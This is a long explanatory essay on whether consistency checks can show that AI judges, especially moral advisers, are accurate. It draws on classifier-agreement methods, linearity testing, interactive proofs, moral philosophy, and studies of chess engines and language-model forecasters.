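
Three judges form three pairs, which is enough to find their three unknown error rates. Suppose the first and second judges agree 74% of the time, the first and third 66%, and the second and third 62%. Their respective error rates are then either 10%, 20% and 30% or 90%, 80% and 70%, since both sets fit the counts equally well. If the first set is correct, the tester has found the best judge by counting agreements.

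Researchers have developed this idea for automatic classifiers, which sort items into categories. In *Estimating the Accuracies of Multiple Classifiers Without Labeled Data*, Jaffe, Nadler and Kluger (2014) proved that, under standard independence assumptions, their estimates of classifiers' accuracies approach the true values as the amount of data grows. In *Estimating Accuracy from Unlabeled Data*, Platanios, Poon and colleagues (2017) added logical relations between categories. For example, a system that learns categories of noun phrases from text can use the fact that nothing is both a city and an animal. On four real data sets, their method estimated accuracy to within a few percentage points.

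Logical relations can sometimes rule out the mirror-image solution, since reversing every correct answer would make "Tuesday" both a city and an animal. Where they don't rule it out, Platanios and colleagues assume that most of the classifiers beat chance. That assumption is easy to accept for recognising cities, and it may be safe for simple moral questions, such as whether to torture someone for fun. On disputed questions, the tester is partly trying to find out whether a model beats chance.

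Independence is the more demanding assumption. *Streaming algorithms for evaluating noisy judges on unlabeled data* (2023) points out that two judges' error rates don't determine the correlation between their errors. For example, two judges who agree 82% of the time could each be wrong on 30% of the questions if they are both wrong on 21%. Independent judges with that error rate would both be wrong on only 9%. If the tester assumes nothing about how the errors are related, 82% agreement is compatible with an average error rate from 9% to 91%.

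### A test for linear functions

Computer scientists have found ways to learn a great deal from consistency without assuming that errors are independent. In the early 1990s, Manuel Blum, Michael Luby and Ronitt Rubinfeld developed a test for programs meant to compute linear functions. In *Linearity Testing*, Minton and Moshkovitz (2010) explain a version for strings of zeros and ones.

Imagine a program that looks at a row of 100 switches and outputs 0 or 1. It computes a linear function if there is some fixed group of switches such that it outputs 1 exactly when an odd number of switches in the group are on. The tester chooses two settings of the row, *x* and *y*, at random. The tester then forms a third setting, *x* + *y*, by starting with *x* and flipping every switch that is on in *y*. For a linear function *f*,

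*f*(*x*) + *f*(*y*) = *f*(*x* + *y*),

where 1 + 1 counts as 0.

There are about 10³⁰ possible settings, so nobody could check them all. But if the program differs from every linear function on at least 10% of settings, each trial has at least a 10% chance of exposing a violation. Such a program would pass 100 trials only about once in 38,000 attempts, so a program that keeps passing is very probably close to some linear function. Two questions per trial wouldn't be enough, because some functions are far from linear even though any two of their answers fit some linear function.

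The test can't show which linear function the program is close to. A program that always outputs 0 passes every trial, since 0 + 0 = 0, and so does a program that uses the wrong group of switches. There are about 10³⁰ linear functions, one for each setting of the row.

Warmbrand explains how Blum, Luby and Rubinfeld dealt with this for arithmetic. Suppose a program should give the remainder when a number is divided by 7. The tester can check that the program's answers for two random numbers add up to its answer for their sum, ignoring multiples of 7. A faulty program that doubles each number before finding the remainder passes this test. The tester therefore adds a "neighbor test", which checks that when the input goes up by one, the output also goes up by one, starting again at 0 after 6. The doubling program fails because its output goes up by two. The neighbor test works because the tester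 knows more about this function than that it is linear.

The same structure can repair occasional errors. To find the remainder of a number, a corrector splits it into two random parts, runs the program on each, adds the answers, and repeats the process with new parts. If the program is right about 80% of inputs, it gets both parts right at least 60% of the time, so after enough repetitions the most common total is almost certainly correct. This works even if the program always gets the original number wrong, because each part on its own is a completely random number.

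### Cross-examining provers

A weak checker can also test claims from a much more powerful system. Computer scientists study this with an interactive proof, in which a "verifier" with limited computing time questions one or more "provers" that have unlimited computing power but that it doesn't trust. In *Non-Deterministic Exponential Time Has Two-Prover Interactive Protocols*, Babai, Fortnow and Lund present a method that begins with a claim about a sum.

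In a small example, the verifier needs the total of *x* + 2*y* over the four cases in which *x* and *y* are each 0 or 1. The correct total is 0 + 1 + 2 + 3 = 6, but a dishonest prover claims it is 7.

1. The verifier asks for a formula in *x* that gives the total over both values of *y*. The correct formula is 2*x* + 2, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 6. The prover needs values that add up to 7, so it gives 3*x* + 2.
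2. The verifier picks a random number for *x*, say 10. The prover's formula gives 32, so it now has to defend the claim that the total over *y* is 32 when *x* is 10. The correct total is 22.
3. The verifier asks for a formula in *y* for this case. The correct one is 10 + 2*y*, but the prover gives 10 + 12*y*, whose values at 0 and 1 add up to 32.
4. The verifier picks a random number for *y*, say 5. The prover's formula gives 70. The verifier puts 10 and 5 into the original expression, *x* + 2*y*, and gets 20.

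The prover's answers were all consistent with each other, and the verifier caught the lie only by comparing the last answer with something it could calculate itself. Each false formula here matches the correct one for at most one value, so if the verifier picks from 1,000 numbers, a lie has at most about a two in a thousand chance of going undetected. A sum over 100 such variables would have about 10³⁰ terms, but the verifier would need only 100 rounds of questions.

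Some claims depend on a record far too long for the verifier to read, such as a proposed solution to a huge puzzle. A single prover could invent entries to suit each question. This is much harder for two provers who can't communicate. The verifier asks one prover all its questions about the record, then asks the other prover one of those questions, chosen at random. The second prover doesn't know what else the verifier asked, so it can't adjust its answer accordingly. If there are 100 questions and the provers are defending a false claim, each round has at least a 1% chance of catching them. They would survive 1,000 rounds at most about once in 23,000 attempts.

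Matching answers alone would prove little, because the provers could have agreed on a false record beforehand. Babai and colleagues therefore require the record to have a special mathematical form, which the verifier checks with a test similar to the linearity test. The verifier also checks the record against a formula derived from the claim. A false record has only a small chance of passing all these checks. The verifier can therefore check any claim that has a proof of at most exponential length, even when the proof is too long for it to read.

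### What moral questions lack

The two-prover method works even when the provers have planned every answer together, as long as they can't communicate during the questioning. Two witnesses, by contrast, are no better than one if they have agreed on a story. A tester can come close to this separation with a language model by asking each question in a new conversation, provided the model has no memory of the earlier ones. So using the same model for both answers doesn't by itself invalidate the check.

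A tester can choose moral dilemmas at random from a list, but there is no known way to split one difficult dilemma into several random ones whose answers determine the answer to the original. So a model that is right about 95% of moral questions could still be wrong about exactly the difficult ones people want its help with, and the tester couldn't use its other answers to correct those mistakes.

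Moral questions also have too little known structure. Someone who knows a linear function's value when each of the 100 switches is on by itself can work out its value for all 10³⁰ settings. Agreed moral verdicts settle far fewer other cases. For example, agreeing that it is wrong to kill one person to save nobody rules out none of the eleven positions on killing one to save others.

Above all, the verifier in the sum example can finish by putting two numbers into a formula, but no one has a comparable formula for whether a chatbot should tell a worried parent what their teenager said in confidence. Some parts of the question may allow a final check, such as whether the law requires disclosure or how often teenagers in similar danger come to harm. Cross-examination could expose a false claim about those facts, but a model that got them all right could still give the teenager's privacy too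 much or too little weight.

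## Whether correct moral and philosophical answers must fit together

Suppose a chatbot tells a school counsellor that she ought to keep a teenager's secret, and also that she ought to tell the worried parent. A tester who counts this as an error assumes that correct moral answers can't conflict. Philosophers disagree about that, and their disagreement affects what a tester can conclude from either a failed check or a passed one.

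Moral realists think moral questions have correct answers regardless of what anyone believes, and they usually expect those answers to be consistent. Constructivists think correctness depends on people's own values and judgments, once those people have made them coherent. Value pluralists think there are several basic values with no common measure, and many add that a person can have two real obligations and be unable to meet both.

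### Rival theories that never contradict themselves

For a realist, consistency rules out some answers but leaves far too many. For example, total and average utilitarians can disagree about whether it is good to add people to the world. Total utilitarians rank outcomes by the sum of everyone's wellbeing, while average utilitarians divide that sum by the number of people. Suppose ten people have a wellbeing of 80 each, and we could add ten more at 40 each without affecting the first ten. The total would rise from 800 to 1,200, but the average would fall from 80 to 60, so total utilitarians would favour adding them and average utilitarians would oppose it.

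Neither group has to contradict itself. Each gives every population a single number and prefers the higher one, so anyone who follows either theory and prefers A to B and B to C will also prefer A to C. Rewording the question or swapping people's names doesn't change the number. When two outcomes contain the same number of people, both theories rank them the same way. A tester who only compared groups of the same size therefore couldn't tell which theory a model was applying, let alone which was correct, no matter how many questions they asked.

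Infinitely many other views are also consistent. One family of theories subtracts a fixed amount from each person's wellbeing before adding up the results. If the amount is 0, this is total utilitarianism. If it is 50, the original ten people count for 300, and adding the other ten lowers the total to 200. Each amount gives a different theory, and all of these theories pass the same checks.

A tester could try to separate the theories with an extra requirement, such as that adding happy people can't make things worse if it affects nobody else. Average utilitarians violate this requirement, but they also reject it, so they wouldn't consider the violation an error. They also have to say that adding one person at −10, whose life is worse than no life, is better than adding ten people at 40, because the average falls to about 72 instead of 60. Total utilitarians have to prefer a thousand people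 with a wellbeing of 1 each to the original ten at 80. These are serious objections, but they depend on moral judgments about the cases, not on a contradiction.

In *Can AI do philosophy?* (2026), an essay for the research organisation Forethought, the blogger Bentham's Bulldog says philosophers plausibly know that average utilitarianism is false. If they do, they must have relied on some moral judgments they already had reason to trust. A tester who wants to say which theory a model should follow must also rely on such judgments.

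### Coherence as the standard of correctness

Some philosophers give coherence a larger role. In 1971 John Rawls proposed a method called reflective equilibrium, which the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Reflective Equilibrium* describes as the dominant method in moral and political philosophy. You start with your considered judgments, the ones you make when you are well informed, calm and have nothing to gain. You then look for general principles that fit and explain them. Where a principle conflicts with a judgment, you revise one or the other. For example, a total utilitarian troubled by the thousand barely happy people might give up the theory or decide that the thousand really are better. In the "wide" version of the method, you also consider rival principles, the arguments for and against them, and relevant theories from outside ethics. You reach equilibrium when your principles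 and judgments agree.

On this account, passing a consistency check counts for more, because coherence reached in the right way helps to justify a moral view. But the method requires much more coherence than these checks typically measure. A chatbot that gives the same verdict on two paraphrases of a question hasn't shown that it could defend the verdict against rival principles.

Coherence can also be too easy to achieve. Catherine Elgin, who defends a version of the method, warns that beliefs may support each other only because someone has ignored whatever counts against them. Norman Daniels therefore requires a person's background theories to have some independent support. Suppose someone believes that nobody should be very badly off and concludes from this that people aren't responsible for their choices. If they then cite that conclusion as a further reason why nobody should be very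 badly off, they have used the same judgment twice without adding support for it.

Sharon Street, a constructivist, ties correctness to coherence. In her view, a person's own values, together with the facts, determine what that person has reason to do. She tested this on Derek Parfit's example of a man who cares about his pleasure and pain in the ordinary way, except that he is indifferent to what happens to him on future Tuesdays. He would choose agony next Tuesday over slight pain on Wednesday. Street argued in 2009 that such a man wouldn't be making a mistake if he were fully coherent.

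It is harder than it looks for a man who doesn't care about pain on future Tuesdays to be coherent. *Against a Defense of Future Tuesday Indifference* (2009), a reply to Street, discusses a version in which his preferences change at midnight as Tuesday begins, and he regrets having scheduled a painful operation for that day. Street had pointed out that his earlier and later selves would then be in conflict. A tester who questioned him only on Mondays might find no inconsistency.

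If Street is right, a coherent chatbot's moral advice could be correct only relative to some set of values. A user with different values would still need to know whether the advice followed from their own. It is also unclear whether a chatbot has values in Street's sense.

The standard objection to both views is that people who start from different judgments can end up with different coherent positions. Richard Brandt argued that initial confidence in a judgment is no reason to think it credible, so a perfectly coherent result might be fiction. Someone who began with an unshakeable conviction that we should kill people at random might still hold it after reaching a coherent position. Even one person might reach different positions by considering the arguments in a different order, as Rawls accepted.

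Freivogel (2023), in *Does reflective equilibrium help us converge?*, ran computer simulations of a formal version of reflective equilibrium. The process increased agreement among the simulated reasoners, but they didn't all reach the same endpoint. Freivogel concludes that reflective equilibrium is best understood as allowing several justified positions.

T. M. Scanlon, another defender of the method, replies that we don't have to accept someone's conclusions as justified just because they searched for equilibrium conscientiously. We can find where their reasoning diverged from ours and ask who made the better judgment there. If we find nothing to criticise on either side, both positions may be equally justified. This reply seems reasonable, but it means that coherence alone doesn't determine which conclusions are justified. Someone comparing a total utilitarian's equilibrium with an average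 utilitarian's still has to decide whose judgments about particular populations were better.

### Obligations that conflict

The other half of the asymmetry, the inference from a contradiction to an error, comes under pressure from philosophers who believe in real moral dilemmas. Suppose you have promised Anna and Ben, separately, to drive each of them to hospital at the same hour, and the hospitals are in opposite directions. It seems that you ought to drive Anna and that you ought to drive Ben. To get a contradiction from these two statements, we need two more principles:

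- If you ought to do each of two things, you ought to do both.
- If you ought to do something, you can do it.

Together the two principles imply that you can drive both friends, which is false. Bernard Williams rejected the first principle in his 1965 paper "Ethical Consistency". Kantians usually keep both principles and deny that both promises still bind you. Utilitarians also deny this, because they recognise only one obligation, to produce the most good.

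Williams pointed out that even if you were right to drive Anna, you may regret letting Ben down and owe him an apology or some help. For Williams, when you feel this regret you acknowledge that Ben had a real claim on you, which you didn't meet. His opponents can reply that you would regret the harm to Ben even if you had never been obliged to drive him. That explains the regret quite well, but it is less good at explaining why you, and not some other driver, should apologise.

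Ruth Barcan Marcus argued in "Moral Dilemmas and Consistency" (1980) that a moral dilemma doesn't show that a person's principles are inconsistent. She imagined a card game in which black cards beat red ones and high cards beat low ones. If one player turns over a red ace and the other a black two, the rules conflict. With a lucky shuffle, however, the players could finish the game without turning over such a pair. Marcus called a set of rules consistent if, in some possible world, everyone can obey all of them in every situation that arises. The rule that you should keep your promises passes this test, even though promises sometimes clash.

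None of this means that contradictory statements can both be true. "You ought to drive Anna" and "you ought to drive Ben" describe conflicting obligations, but "you ought to drive Anna" and "it is false that you ought to drive Anna" contradict each other, and Williams and Marcus would not accept both. The two cases are easy to confuse in English because "you ought not to tell the parent" can mean either that you have a duty to keep quiet or only that you have no duty to tell. A tester can check for an unambiguous contradiction by asking whether telling the parent is obligatory and then, separately, whether it is optional or forbidden.

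Dilemmas could excuse some of the failures that testers have recorded. A chatbot that answers "no" both to leaving an important call to help a roommate and to staying on the call might mean that each choice would wrong somebody. The tester can check by showing the chatbot both answers at once. Someone who sees a dilemma should stand by both answers and be able to name the two obligations. But a dilemma can't explain why a verdict on the same option changes when only the wording does, since rewording a question creates no new obligation.

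### Values without a common scale

A pluralist may also reject checks that measure every choice on a single scale. Isaiah Berlin held that values such as liberty, equality and mercy have no common measure. *The Specification Trap* (2025) argues that if he is right, no consistent utility function, which would give every outcome a single score, can represent human values completely. Anyone who tries to build one must weight the values arbitrarily, let the ranking shift with the context, or leave some values out.

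A judge can be consistent without scoring every option on a single scale. Someone choosing between a career in philosophy and one in consulting may find that neither is better. If the consulting firm then raises its offer slightly, the new offer is better than the old one, but the person may reasonably still find it no better than philosophy. This would be a contradiction if "neither is better" meant "exactly equal", because improving one of two equal options should make it the better one. Ruth Chang argues that options can instead be "on a par", meaning they are comparable but neither is better and they aren't equal. A tester who records every "neither" as a tie would therefore count errors where there may be none.

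Because two options can be on a par, a chatbot that recommends a career in philosophy one day and in consulting the next, to the same person with the same facts, may have made two acceptable recommendations. It has still made an error if it claimed each day that the other career would be a mistake.

### The web of truth

In *Can AI Rely on the Systematicity of Truth?*, Queloz (2025) asks what pluralism would mean for language models that learn from incomplete and partly false text. Queloz starts from a reason for optimism offered by Dario Amodei, Anthropic's chief executive, who said that true things are connected in a "relatively simple web of truth" that lies don't fit into. Queloz calls truths systematic if they are consistent and support one another, so that some can be worked out from the rest.

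Queloz borrows an example from the philosopher Nicholas Rescher. A noughts-and-crosses grid contains a single X, in the left-hand square of the middle row. Suppose we know that there is exactly one X, that it isn't in the top or bottom row, and that it isn't in the right-hand square of the middle row. We can then infer, without being told, that the X isn't in the right-hand column. A model could in principle fill gaps in its training data in the same way. It could also correct errors, much as a detective can expose witnesses who have agreed on a false story when it conflicts with an established fact.

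Queloz argues that we can't count on correct answers in ethics to fit together. If you believe both that Paris is west of Prague and that it is east of Prague, you have made a mistake and should be less confident of both beliefs until you find it. But if you believe that honesty requires you to tell a friend something and that kindness requires you not to, both beliefs may be true. You then have to decide which value matters more in this case, and you may still regret overriding the other. A developer who filters such conflicts out of a model's moral training data could be removing part of what the model needs to learn.

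Queloz also doubts that we should expect moral truths to form a tidy system. Geographical truths fit together because they describe one planet, but our values come from many traditions that history has mixed together. Queloz thinks anyone who believes these values form a system should explain how that happened. Realists can answer that history explains our moral beliefs but doesn't settle what is morally true. But Queloz notes that some realists, including Sophie Grace Chappell, accept that the truth about values is unsystematic.

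Pluralism weakens the inference from contradiction to error less than it may seem to. "Honesty counts in favour of telling" and "kindness counts against it" are compatible, just as "the flat is cheap" and "the flat is noisy" are, so a sound consistency check would not flag a model for affirming both. If the same model answers that telling is the right decision overall and then, about the same case, that it isn't, it has contradicted itself, and pluralism does not justify that.

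Queloz's argument has more force against trusting a model because it passes a consistency check. If moral truths give each other little support, a verdict's fit with the model's other verdicts is only weak evidence for it. A very tidy set of verdicts might even be a bad sign, since a model could produce it by considering only one value. The argument's strength depends on how unsystematic ethics is, and Queloz claims only that it is at least partly unsystematic. Some moral truths clearly do support others. For example, if it is wrong to kick dogs because it hurts them, it is wrong to kick cats too.

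Queloz concludes that people will have to keep making many practical decisions themselves. A model might list every relevant consideration and predict how much weight a user would give each one, but in Queloz's view only the user can decide what matters most to them. This is a reason to treat a model's verdict as advice, but it doesn't help a tester find out whether the advice is good.

### Replacing the answer key

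Snoswell, Kilov and Lazar argue in *Beyond Verdicts* (2026) that, except in extreme cases, researchers should stop looking for moral ground truth, because reasonable people disagree about most complex moral problems. They surveyed 69 papers that evaluated language models' moral competence. Of these, 52 compared the models' judgments with a reference standard, such as the opinions of paid online workers, and 28 measured consistency.

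A majority vote doesn't solve this, they add, because a group's combined opinions can be inconsistent. The table shows how this can happen with three people who each hold consistent views about a lie.

| | Did the lie do harm? | Is every harmful lie wrong? | Was this lie wrong? |
|---|---|---|---|
| First person | Yes | Yes | Yes |
| Second person | Yes | No | No |
| Third person | No | Yes | No |
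| Majority | Yes | Yes | No |

A model that matched the majority on every question would get a perfect score and contradict itself.

Snoswell and colleagues want to measure whether a model is reasonable rather than whether it is accurate. In their account, a reasonable agent gives verdicts within an acceptable range, supports them with adequate reasons, treats morally similar situations alike, and makes only reasonable mistakes. They value consistency mainly because it helps people cooperate. If you know how an agent responds to moral reasons, you can predict what it will do and take precautions. This is useful even if the agent is wrong, so their claim is weaker than the claim that consistent verdicts are likely to be true.

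The proposal does claim more than the absence of detected error, but only because of its other three requirements. Somebody has to decide which verdicts are acceptable and which reasons are adequate. The range of acceptable verdicts then works as a looser answer key, which rules out random killing but might allow both total and average utilitarianism. Snoswell and colleagues count ten papers that assess whether verdicts are reasonable, yet they call the question of an acceptable range "still untouched". They found no paper that tested whether the reasons a model gave actually led to its verdict.

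A related study, *Discerning What Matters* (Kilov, Hendy and colleagues, 2026), compared moral reasoning without an answer key. In it, 590 people compared pairs of responses to twelve published moral scenarios. The responses came from six language models and from people without philosophical training, and the researchers had picked the best human response for each scenario. Participants judged the responses on five measures, including which one better identified the morally important facts. No model did significantly worse than the humans on any measure. In a second experiment, the researchers wrote new scenarios that buried the important facts among irrelevant ones. Several models did significantly worse than people at finding those facts, a weakness that consistency checks could easily miss.

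Bentham's Bulldog is more optimistic, putting the odds at perhaps 60% that people could in principle build AIs that discover the right answers to important moral questions. One argument is that humans acquired some philosophical knowledge even though evolution selected them for reproduction, so AIs deliberately trained to reason well might acquire more. Bentham's Bulldog doesn't rest the case on consistency, and concedes that careful reasoning might only make an AI's beliefs more coherent without correcting its mistaken starting points.

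The essay gives more weight to convergence. Human philosophers could grade the quality of AIs' reasoning, and the improved AIs could then grade the next generation. If several AIs developed this way reached the same conclusion, Bentham's Bulldog would count that as evidence of truth. As with witnesses, their agreement is weaker evidence if they share mistakes, and Bentham's Bulldog expects AIs to pick up many human intuitions from their training data.

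Another plan in the essay, from the researcher Carl Shulman, is for developers to build AIs with different approaches to reasoning, such as giving more or less weight to intuitions or to simple theories. They would test the AIs on questions with checkable answers, in areas like mathematics and forecasting, and then ask the most accurate ones about philosophy. Those AIs would have a record of being right, which is positive evidence that a consistency check can't provide. But Bentham's Bulldog acknowledges that good reasoning about checkable questions may not be enough for ethics if the right answer also depends on having the right moral intuitions. An AI that favours total utilitarianism and one that favours average utilitarianism might forecast elections equally well.

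## Chess, forecasts and exam questions, where the truth can be found out

Chess games have results, forecast events happen or don't, and exam questions have answer keys, so researchers can measure a system's consistency and accuracy separately and see how closely the two are related. The relationship depends on which kind of consistency they measure and how hard the questions are.

### Superhuman chess engines

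Leela Chess Zero is an open-source chess engine that plays far better than any human. It rates every position on a scale from −1, a certain loss for the side to move, to 1, a certain win. In 2023 Fluri and colleagues tested these ratings with four checks:

- Position mirroring: if White and Black exchange positions, the rating should stay the same.
- Forced moves: if a player has only one legal move, playing it shouldn't change that player's prospects.
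- Recommended moves: playing the engine's own choice of best move should barely change the rating, because the rating already assumes best play.
- Board transformations: if there are no pawns and nobody can castle, rotating or reflecting the board makes no difference.

The first three checks used 400,000 positions from a database of games. The last used 200,000 artificial positions, because positions without pawns are rare in real games. The table shows how often two ratings that should have matched differed by more than a given amount.

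| Check | More than 0.05 | More than 0.25 | More than 0.5 |
|---|---|---|---|
| Board transformations | 20.2% | 0.6% | 0.09% |
| Recommended moves | 19.5% | 0.2% | 0.03% |
| Forced moves | 6.3% | 0.05% | 0.01% |
| Position mirroring | 0.4% | 0.01% | under 0.01% |

Large contradictions were rare, but 0.09% of 200,000 positions is still about 180. In one position from a master-level game, Leela gave Black a 68% chance of winning and recommended a rook move. After that move, it gave Black no chance because White could force checkmate. A person can tell which rating was wrong by verifying the checkmate on the board.

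More computing power reduced failures, but slowly. Leela examined 400 possible future positions before giving each rating in the table. When Fluri and colleagues raised this to 3,200, eight times as many, failures fell by a factor of between 3 and 6.6. The decline was fairly steady, and if it continued, cutting failures a hundredfold would take between 160 and 6,000 times as much search.

Random sampling also missed many of the worst cases. To find more of them, Fluri and colleagues used a genetic algorithm, which repeatedly alters test positions to increase the contradiction. When Leela examined 1,600 future positions, differences above 0.75 appeared in 0.01% of random positions and, across three runs of the algorithm, in 0.08% to 0.2% of the positions it produced. Small differences were less common in the algorithm's positions, so counting every difference above 0.05 would have made the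 random sample look like the harder test.

Stockfish, another superhuman engine that searches for moves differently, also failed all four checks in some positions. Fluri and colleagues concluded that a stronger engine isn't necessarily more consistent.

An engine can beat every human and still rate one position in two very different ways, because winning at chess only requires choosing better moves than the opponent over a whole game. A bad rating does no harm unless it leads to a bad move that the opponent can exploit. Leela's results therefore show that its ratings are good on the whole, but a few could still be badly wrong. An AI adviser with an excellent record could likewise give a few badly wrong answers, and a user who asks it about one important decision could receive one of them.

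### Early language models as forecasters and judges

Language models were much less consistent than chess engines in 2023. Fluri and colleagues asked GPT-3.5-turbo and GPT-4, OpenAI's leading models at the time, for forecasts that nobody could score yet. They checked whether the forecasts were consistent across paraphrases and negations, followed Bayes' rule, and moved in the only possible direction over time. For example, the number of people who have ever climbed Everest can't fall, and the men's 100-metre world record can't get slower.

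| Check | Strong violations, GPT-3.5-turbo | Strong violations, GPT-4 |
|---|---|---|
| Negation | 52.6% | 10.9% |
| Paraphrase | 30.8% | 12.5% |
| Change over time | 42.0% | 16.0% |
| Bayes' rule | 68.6% | 58.8% |

GPT-4 improved a great deal on the first three checks and only a little on Bayes' rule. Fluri and colleagues took this as a sign that complicated checks might still reveal mistakes after models learned to pass simple ones.

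The rows are harder to compare with each other, because a "strong" violation means something different in each. On the negation check, the sum of the two probabilities had to differ from 100% by more than 20 percentage points. On Bayes' rule, the score was the square root of the difference between the two products, so a difference of just over 4 points was enough. GPT-4 may well have found Bayes' rule harder, but the gap between 10.9% and 58.8% exaggerates how much harder.

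GPT-3.5-turbo was more consistent in bail decisions. Fluri and colleagues asked it to decide on bail for 1,560 real suspects, and then again after making each suspect's criminal record better or worse in ten ways. For 78 suspects, or 5%, the model refused bail with one record but granted it with a worse one. The researchers suggest the rate was low because each case consisted of only a few facts, so the model could apply a simple rule, though not necessarily a good one.

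Another legal test used a smaller model trained on cases from the European Court of Human Rights. The researchers reworded one fact in each of 500 cases and checked by hand that the meaning hadn't changed. When they chose the fact at random, the verdict changed only when the model had been close to undecided, a result that on its own would have made the model look reliable. But when they chose the fact to which the model gave the most weight, half of its "no violation" verdicts changed, compared with 7% of its "violation" verdicts.

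### Putting a price on a contradiction

Paleka and colleagues measure the contradictions in a forecaster's predictions by the profit a trader could guarantee by betting against them. This gives testers a common unit for comparing forecasters.

Suppose a forecaster gives a candidate a 50% chance of winning and, when asked separately, a 60% chance of not winning. Paleka and colleagues imagine a market in which a trader can change either number. If the trader raises the probability of something that then happens, the market pays the trader, in dollars, the natural logarithm of the ratio of the new probability to the old one. If the trader lowered it, the trader pays the market by the same formula.

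The trader's best plan here is to change the 50% to about 45% and the 60% to about 55%, so that the two add up to 100%.

- If the candidate wins, the trader loses about 11 cents on the first question and gains about 12 cents on the second.
- If the candidate doesn't win, the trader gains about 10 cents on the first question and loses about 9 cents on the second.

The trader makes about one cent either way, so the contradiction scores 0.01. Paleka and colleagues count any score of 0.01 or more as a failure. Consistent forecasts score zero because no plan guarantees a profit against them.

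The formula penalizes errors more heavily near 0% and 100%. A forecaster who gives the candidate an 89% chance of winning and a 1% chance of not winning also misses 100% by ten points, but the score is more than five times as high. Profits from different checks can also be added together, unlike the separate scores that Fluri and colleagues used.

### Do consistent forecasters forecast better?

Paleka and colleagues tested eight language models, including GPT-4o and Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with and without an instruction to reason step by step. They used 242 questions from forecasting websites and 1,000 that a program wrote from news articles. The answers to all the questions were known by the time of the analysis, so every forecaster had a Brier score as well as a consistency score.

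The table shows the correlation between forecasters' contradiction scores and their Brier scores. Lower is better on both, so a positive correlation means that more consistent forecasters tended to be more accurate. A correlation of 1 would mean that Brier scores rose exactly in line with contradiction scores.

| What the check requires | Website questions | News questions |
|---|---|---|
| An event and its opposite add up to 100% | 0.60 | −0.36 |
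| Paraphrases get the same probability | 0.57 | 0.13 |
| An event is no likelier than anything it implies | 0.51 | 0.21 |
| A plus B equals "A or B" plus "A and B" | 0.20 | 0.02 |
| "A and B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.68 | 0.54 |
| "A or B" stays within the limits set by A and B | 0.14 | −0.24 |
| "A or B" equals A plus "B without A" | 0.20 | 0.63 |
| A times "B given A" equals "A and B" | 0.92 | 0.71 |
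| The same rule for three events in a row | 0.78 | 0.75 |
| A equals its average with and without B, weighted by the chance of B | 0.20 | −0.11 |
| All ten together | 0.62 | 0.49 |

How closely a forecaster's consistency tracks its accuracy varies widely. On website questions, a forecaster's contradictions about conditional probabilities were almost enough to predict its accuracy, but on news questions, forecasters that contradicted themselves more on negations were, if anything, slightly more accurate.

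With so few forecasters, some of these numbers are probably flukes. Paleka and colleagues also used a second measure of contradiction, based on how far the forecasts strayed from what a consistent forecaster would produce by chance. Switching to it raised the correlation for the last single check in the table from 0.20 to 0.77 on website questions, although the forecasts were identical. The two checks that multiply conditional probabilities are more convincing because their correlations stayed between 0.69 and 0.92 on both sets of questions and by both measures. They are also two of the three checks that catch a forecaster who always answers 50%.

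Even a reliable correlation wouldn't show that consistency makes forecasts accurate. General ability could explain both, since a more capable model may be better at arithmetic with probabilities and at judging what will happen. Similarly, shoe size correlates with reading ability among schoolchildren because older children have bigger feet and read better.

Paleka and colleagues compared the consistency checks with a general-knowledge exam called MMLU. The models' error rates on its college-level questions had a correlation of 0.55 with their Brier scores on website questions and 0.38 on news questions. The correlations for the ten checks combined were slightly higher, at 0.62 and 0.49, and clearly higher with the second measure of consistency, at 0.85 and 0.66. So the checks may capture something about forecasting that a general exam doesn't. But exam results are a rough measure of ability,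 and adjusting a forecaster's answers to make them more consistent didn't reliably improve its accuracy.

The result may not carry over to other kinds of question either. Paleka and colleagues mention an earlier study by Raj and others that found little or no correlation between consistency across paraphrases and accuracy on TruthfulQA, a set of questions that many people get wrong because of popular misconceptions. Rewording a question doesn't remove an error the model has learned.

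### Forecasting in late 2026

AI forecasters have improved greatly since those studies. The forecasting website Metaculus regularly compares a team of ten professional forecasters with a team of the ten best bots. *FutureEval Summer 2026 Results* (Wilson, 2026) reports that the professionals' lead fell from 20 points per question in the second quarter of 2025 to 1.25 in spring 2026 and 0.26 in the summer. The summer lead is far too small to distinguish from luck, but four of the ten professionals still beat every bot individually.

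The Forecasting Research Institute's *AI models have likely reached parity with superforecasters on ForecastBench* reports a similar result on a different test. Superforecasters are people with exceptional records in forecasting contests. Good Judgment's *Not So Fast* objects that the human forecasts date from 2024 while the AI systems have kept improving, and the institute warns that its comparison grows less reliable over time. In *Tetlock Among the Machines*, de Neufville (2026) says he now thinks language models are close to the best human forecasters, though a year earlier he had argued that they couldn't compete. He works with a company that builds AI forecasters.

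Models with near-human accuracy still contradict themselves. *Dutch Books for Language Models* (Andrews and Sarkar, 2026) tested fifteen models, including Anthropic's Claude Fable 5 and several versions of OpenAI's GPT-5.6. Each model received the last 60 daily returns of an unnamed stock and estimated the chance that the next day's return would fall in a certain range. The four ranges used can be combined into 14 questions, and each question was asked in a separate conversation.

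In one case, a model gave a stock a 40% chance of a small fall, a 38.33% chance of a small rise and an 81.67% chance of one or the other. At prices set by these forecasts, a trader could spend 78.33 cents on two tickets, one that pays $1 after a small fall and one that pays $1 after a small rise, and sell a ticket that pays $1 in either case for 81.67 cents. The payouts cancel out whatever the stock does, so the trader keeps 3.34 cents, or 1.11 cents per $1 ticket.

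Andrews and Sarkar calculated the largest profit of this kind for every stock and day, using all 14 answers at once. This finds any contradiction among them, including ones that a fixed list of checks would miss. The average profit ranged from 0.2 cents per dollar for GPT-OSS-120B, which OpenAI released in August 2025, to 20 cents for Mistral Small 3.2. Brier scores ranged only from 0.197 to 0.216, but ranking the models by Brier score gave a very similar order to ranking them by profit, with a correlation of 0.91.

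This is the strongest recent evidence that consistency and accuracy go together across models, but stock returns are a special case. It is hard to predict much about tomorrow's return beyond how often such returns usually occur. A model that estimates those frequencies correctly from the past 60 days will be both consistent and about as accurate as possible, so the consistency and accuracy scores may largely measure the same skill. Some of the models may also have seen the actual returns in training, which Andrews and Sarkar warn could affect their Brier scores. GPT-OSS-120B does not have this problem because it was released before the period they tested.

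Consistency was much easier to measure than accuracy. The profits, which measured consistency, clearly separated 101 of the 105 pairs of models, while the Brier scores, which measured accuracy, clearly separated only 32. Consistency is therefore attractive for quick comparisons, provided that it is linked to accuracy on the questions at hand.

GPT-OSS-120B gave exactly the same answer all five times to 95% of the questions, so a tester who only repeated questions would have found almost nothing wrong with it. Averaging its answers removed few of the contradictions. Irrelevant remarks in the prompt, such as "I had coffee this morning" and "My phone battery is at 70%", made it less consistent, and the worst one increased the profit about tenfold. When the model received all 14 questions together, the contradictions almost disappeared.

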